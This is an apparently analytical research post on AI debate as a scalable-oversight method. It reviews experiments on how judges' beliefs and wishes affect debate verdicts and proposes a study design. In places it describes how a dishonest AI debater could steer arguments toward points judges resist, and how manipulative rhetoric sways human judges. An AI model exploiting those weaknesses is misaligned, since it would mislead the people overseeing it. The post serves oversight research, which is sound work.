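*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Developers can reduce random errors by asking people more questions, but this doesn't help if the errors are all in the same direction. The post proposes a debate in which one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacker may overwrite the human's answers to a small fraction of questions, so the defender wins only with an argument that still holds despite that many human errors.

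This protection depends on which questions people have to answer. They might be wrong about few everyday questions but most of the unusual ones that trained debaters raise. If judges resist unwelcome conclusions, a debater defending a pleasant falsehood would benefit from steering the argument towards points where the honest answer is unpleasant.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

The experiments that come closest to testing motivated skepticism in AI debate concern what judges believe. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) were 68 Americans chosen from 650 candidates. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They judged factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than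 surgical masks.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, played the debaters and the consultant. Each session had three rounds, during which the judges could ask questions. They said whether the claim was true, and how confident they were, both before and after the session. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows how often the judges were right:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
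|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. The two groups were about equally accurate before the debates, so their general beliefs had little effect on how often they were right. For example, a belief in masks could lead someone to accept or reject the claim about cloth masks, because they might want it to be false or might already know that surgical masks are better. The equal gains therefore don't show whether sceptics resisted unwelcome evidence.

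The consultancies are more informative about doubt, because Rahman and colleagues report separately on consultants who argued for the judge's first answer and consultants who argued against it. Their figures imply these shares of judges who ended up on the consultant's side:

| Consultant's position | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
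| Against the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% | 24 points |

Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but judges adopted the consultant's answer in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them. Judges also distinguished true answers from false ones better in those sessions. The quantity-of-processing view predicts this pattern if people dislike being contradicted, because they should then examine contradiction closely and accept agreement with little scrutiny.

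But a judge with no preference could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose a judge starts at 3 to 1 in favour of his first answer. A consultant's argument multiplies the odds of the consultant's answer by nine if that answer is true and by three if it is false. If the consultant agrees with him, the judge ends up 96% sure of the consultant's answer when it is true and 90% sure when it is false. If the consultant disagrees, the figures are 75% and 50%. The stronger argument therefore adds 6 points to the judge's confidence after agreement and 25 after disagreement, purely because he started with a belief.

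The pattern is also statistically weak. The effect of the consultant being right was about 16 points larger after disagreement than after agreement. This difference falls just short of significance even when the sessions are treated as independent, which they were not because each judge took part in several.

The debates also fit the expectation view, since people who are surer should need more evidence to change their minds. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. However, people may also be surest of what they most want to be true.

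Rahman and colleagues chose judges for their beliefs and gave none of them a reason to want a particular answer. A sceptic who has refused a vaccine may well hope that it doesn't work, but the study did not measure such hopes. It also did not measure how much argument people wanted, since every session had a fixed number of rounds. A revised version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges of claims about climate change, and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects. Climate change raises the same difficulty as COVID-19, because people's beliefs about it are often tied to their political wishes.

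### Judges with beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). People probably have weaker wishes about what is true on these subjects than on vaccines, so the experiment comes closer to studying belief alone.

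The researchers first asked people about the general subject, then arranged the groups so that about half held the right general belief and half the wrong one. For instance, a person who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed would probably give the wrong answer to a question about American policy on them in the 1970s. Each person judged only one case, so one debate could not influence how they judged another. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words. Neither had information about the judge's beliefs.

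Judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no reliable difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). People can therefore correct mistaken beliefs by reading a debate, at least when they have little reason to care about the answer. Accuracy improved more in this experiment than in Rahman and colleagues' study. But the judges here were less accurate to begin with and the debaters were newer models, so the comparison does not show that the earlier judges improved less because of what they wanted to be true.

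The judges' final accuracy was also modest, at 57.6%. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. Judges who began with low confidence improved by about four points more than those who began with high confidence. The direction fits the expectation view, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The same researchers used AI models as judges and told some of them what to believe. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the right general belief, its accuracy rose slightly after debate, from 91% to 93%, and when it was told to hold the wrong one, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. The two sets of judges moved further apart after reading the same debates, much as supporters and opponents of capital punishment did in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment. The researchers varied only the stated belief,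 so judges can diverge without being given a stake in the answer. However, the instructions also told the model to answer from its assigned point of view, and it may simply have complied.

Neither experiment can show whether people demand more proof of an answer because they dislike it. Both selected or balanced participants by their beliefs, without changing which answer they wanted.

### What the three views predict for a debate

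In a debate, an unwelcome verdict is one that the judge would reach by accepting the answer he or she hoped was false. The three views of doubt about medical results make different predictions about how a judge would treat it:

| View | Requests for more rounds | Strong case for an unwelcome truth | Weak case for a welcome falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity-of-processing view | More when the unwelcome answer is ahead | Judge accepts it after close examination | Judge often accepts it unchecked |
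| Simple defence view | No clear prediction | Judge rejects it | Judge accepts it |
| Expectation view | Equal for judges with the same prior beliefs | Judge accepts it as readily as a welcome truth | Judge rejects it as readily as an unwelcome falsehood |

The simple defence view does not predict how many rounds a judge would request. A judge who will reject the unwelcome answer regardless of the argument learns nothing useful from another round, but might request one hoping that the debater defending the welcome answer will recover.

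Kunda's version of the defence view allows strong arguments to persuade people, so, like the quantity-of-processing view, it predicts that judges will accept a well-supported unwelcome truth. But Kunda's version predicts that judges will use the extra rounds mostly to put hard questions to the debater they want to lose, while the quantity-of-processing view predicts that they will question both debaters. Researchers could test this by sorting the judges' questions by which debater they challenge.

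### Why counting rounds is not enough

Suppose every round of a debate favours the same answer and triples its odds. Anna, the judge, starts at even odds and requires 3 to 1 for a welcome verdict but 9 to 1 for an unwelcome one. She needs one round to accept the welcome verdict and two to accept the unwelcome one.

Ben requires odds of 3 to 1 for any verdict, but he starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the unwelcome answer is right. The first round brings him to even odds and the second to 3 to 1, so he needs two rounds to accept it. His odds for the welcome answer are already 3 to 1 before he reads anything, but if everyone has to read the opening statements, he will read one round before accepting it. Ben and Anna therefore read the same number of rounds for each verdict, although Anna has a stricter standard for bad news and Ben merely thinks it unlikely.

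Clara could produce the same counts in another way. She starts at even odds and requires 3 to 1 for either verdict, but she discounts arguments for the unwelcome answer, so that each round multiplies its odds by about 1.7 instead of 3. The probabilities that these judges give the unwelcome answer would distinguish them:

| Judge | Before the debate | After one round | After two rounds | Why the judge needs a second round |
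|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 75% | 90% | Stricter standard for unwelcome answers |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 75% | Prior belief that the answer is false |
| Clara | 50% | 63% | 75% | Less weight given to unwelcome arguments |

Michael and colleagues collected judges' probabilities at every turn, so researchers could use their procedure with few changes. Their questions are unsuitable for studying prior beliefs, because the judges knew nothing about the stories and began 91% of debates with a probability between 45% and 55%. But starting near even odds helps in a study of wishes, because the judges have little expectation that could be mistaken for a preference. Researchers would still need to give them a reason to prefer one answer.

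Even if Ben starts out thinking the unwelcome answer is unlikely, he may think so because he wants it to be false. Participants in Ditto and colleagues' 2003 experiment seemed to do this, while observers thought both results equally likely. Researchers would therefore have to create the wish themselves and measure belief before and after doing so.

### An experiment on wishes in debate

The experiment needs questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell useful scrutiny from mere reluctance to accept the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model. Its AI debaters argued about detective stories with known culprits, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers added the same kinds of manipulative rhetoric to one side or the other, which shifted human judges towards whichever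 side used it.

A study of wishes could use a similar mirrored design. Suppose two AI systems argue about whether the cook or the gardener stole a necklace. Each judge first reads a short summary of the case and estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty. The judge then receives a randomly assigned ticket that pays £20 either if the cook did it or if the gardener did. Both groups of judges read the same arguments, so an argument that is welcome to one group is unwelcome to the other. Half of each group would read the cook's accuser first and half the gardener's, because the order of speakers can influence a verdict.

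The ticket pays if the suspect it names was guilty, whatever the judge decides, so the judge has a reason to hope for that verdict but gains nothing by choosing it dishonestly. The judge would also earn money for accuracy under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, adapted to pay a positive sum. A cautious judge might then back the other suspect to be sure of earning something, which would hide the effect of hoping for one verdict. The researchers could prevent this by tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to pay for the ticket or for accuracy.

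After handing out the tickets, the researchers would ask half the judges for their probabilities again before the debate. If judges with a cook ticket now think the cook is more likely to be guilty than judges with a gardener ticket do, their wish has changed their expectations. The other half would answer again only after the opening statements, in case people repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

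From then on, judges would give probabilities after each round and decide whether to continue. The scoring rule penalises extra rounds equally for both answers, so a neutral judge has no reason to treat them differently. If three rounds in four favour the truth and each triples the odds on the suspect it favours, a judge who started at even odds and wanted only the best score should stop at 81 to 1 for either suspect. Judges who stopped at lower odds for the suspect on their ticket than for the other would be demanding less proof for that answer.

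Another group of observers would judge the same debates, knowing that someone else held the ticket. Comparing their verdicts with the ticket holders' would show whether ticket holders were stricter about unwelcome answers or more lenient about welcome ones. The enzyme experiments usually could not tell these apart.

Finally, the researchers would score accuracy separately for welcome and unwelcome truths. The quantity-of-processing view predicts that judges will make few mistakes when accepting an unwelcome answer and more when accepting a welcome one. The simple defence view predicts that strong evidence will do little to help judges accept an unwelcome truth. If only expectations matter, judges who gave the same probabilities after receiving their tickets should be equally accurate whether the truth is welcome or unwelcome.

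Suppose 50% of judges ask for more argument when the unwelcome answer is ahead after the opening statements, and 30% when the welcome answer is ahead. The main comparison would need about 93 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. To explain the difference, the researchers would also have to compare the ticket holders who had unwelcome news with the observers. If 40% of observers asked for more argument, that comparison would need about 390 people in each group.

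Winning £20 matters less to most people than being healthy, so a null result would not show that judges are neutral when the stakes are high. Researchers could raise the stakes by having the AI systems debate whether the judge's own solution to a hard reasoning problem was correct. However, they could not randomly assign which verdict a judge wanted, since people usually want to be right. Judges would also know things about their own reasoning that observers did not. The ticket experiment gives a cleaner comparison and should come first.

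### How a debate differs from a clinic

A patient who receives good news usually hears no one argue against it, while the judge of a debate hears objections even to a welcome answer, because the opposing debater has every reason to raise them. If people accept good news too easily because they do not think of objections, debate should help by supplying them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *Confirmation bias* that reading arguments for both sides makes people less ready to defer to an AI model. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question a model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Half first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers.

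On average, the odds these people gave the model's preferred answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold increase among people who had not read the arguments. Those who had read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Reading both arguments did not make people more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate. Reading objections may therefore make people more hesitant to accept the model's answer, whether it is false or true.

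An opposing debater could also make it easier for a judge to doubt an unwelcome answer. On Kunda's account, people need respectable reasons for motivated doubt. Patients have to think of those reasons themselves, whereas the opponent would give the judge a professional-quality case against the answer. Debate might therefore reduce the bias towards good news that comes from thinking too little, but increase the bias that comes from picking the reasons one prefers.

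The opponent's objections also help only if the judge reads them. In a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching to a different preferred answer, so the debaters could not challenge the judge's final reasoning. Judges who want one answer to be true might be especially prone to stop as soon as it seems more probable.

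Many judges will not prefer either verdict. The people deciding questions about science fiction stories had nothing at stake but their score, and much routine checking of AI answers is probably similar. But an employee deciding whether a new AI system is safe enough to release has a reason to want a favourable verdict if an unfavourable one would delay a product or discredit a colleague's work. So does a patient who asks two AI systems to argue about a diagnosis. People may also resent an unwelcome answer because it comes from a machine, but that is a separate question, and in a debate a machine argues for the welcome answer too.

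Extra scrutiny of unwelcome answers may also be useful. In Dawson and colleagues' card experiments, students reasoned better when they disliked the rule they were testing. In the model of the three standards of proof, lowering the uneven judge's standard for unwelcome answers to 3 to 1 would have made the verdicts fairer but less accurate. Raising the standard for welcome answers to 9 to 1 would have made them fairer and more accurate, but would have required more reading.

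Organisers of debates could require several rounds before any verdict, as Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did for other reasons. This would stop judges from ending a debate as soon as they liked the answer, though it could not make them read the remaining rounds carefully.

The organisers of a debate could also combine the verdicts of several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups by vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. But voting can cancel out the judges' wishes only if they want different things. If everyone on the panel hopes that the same AI system is safe, a majority vote will preserve the bias, and the organisers would do better to include people who have no stake in the answer.
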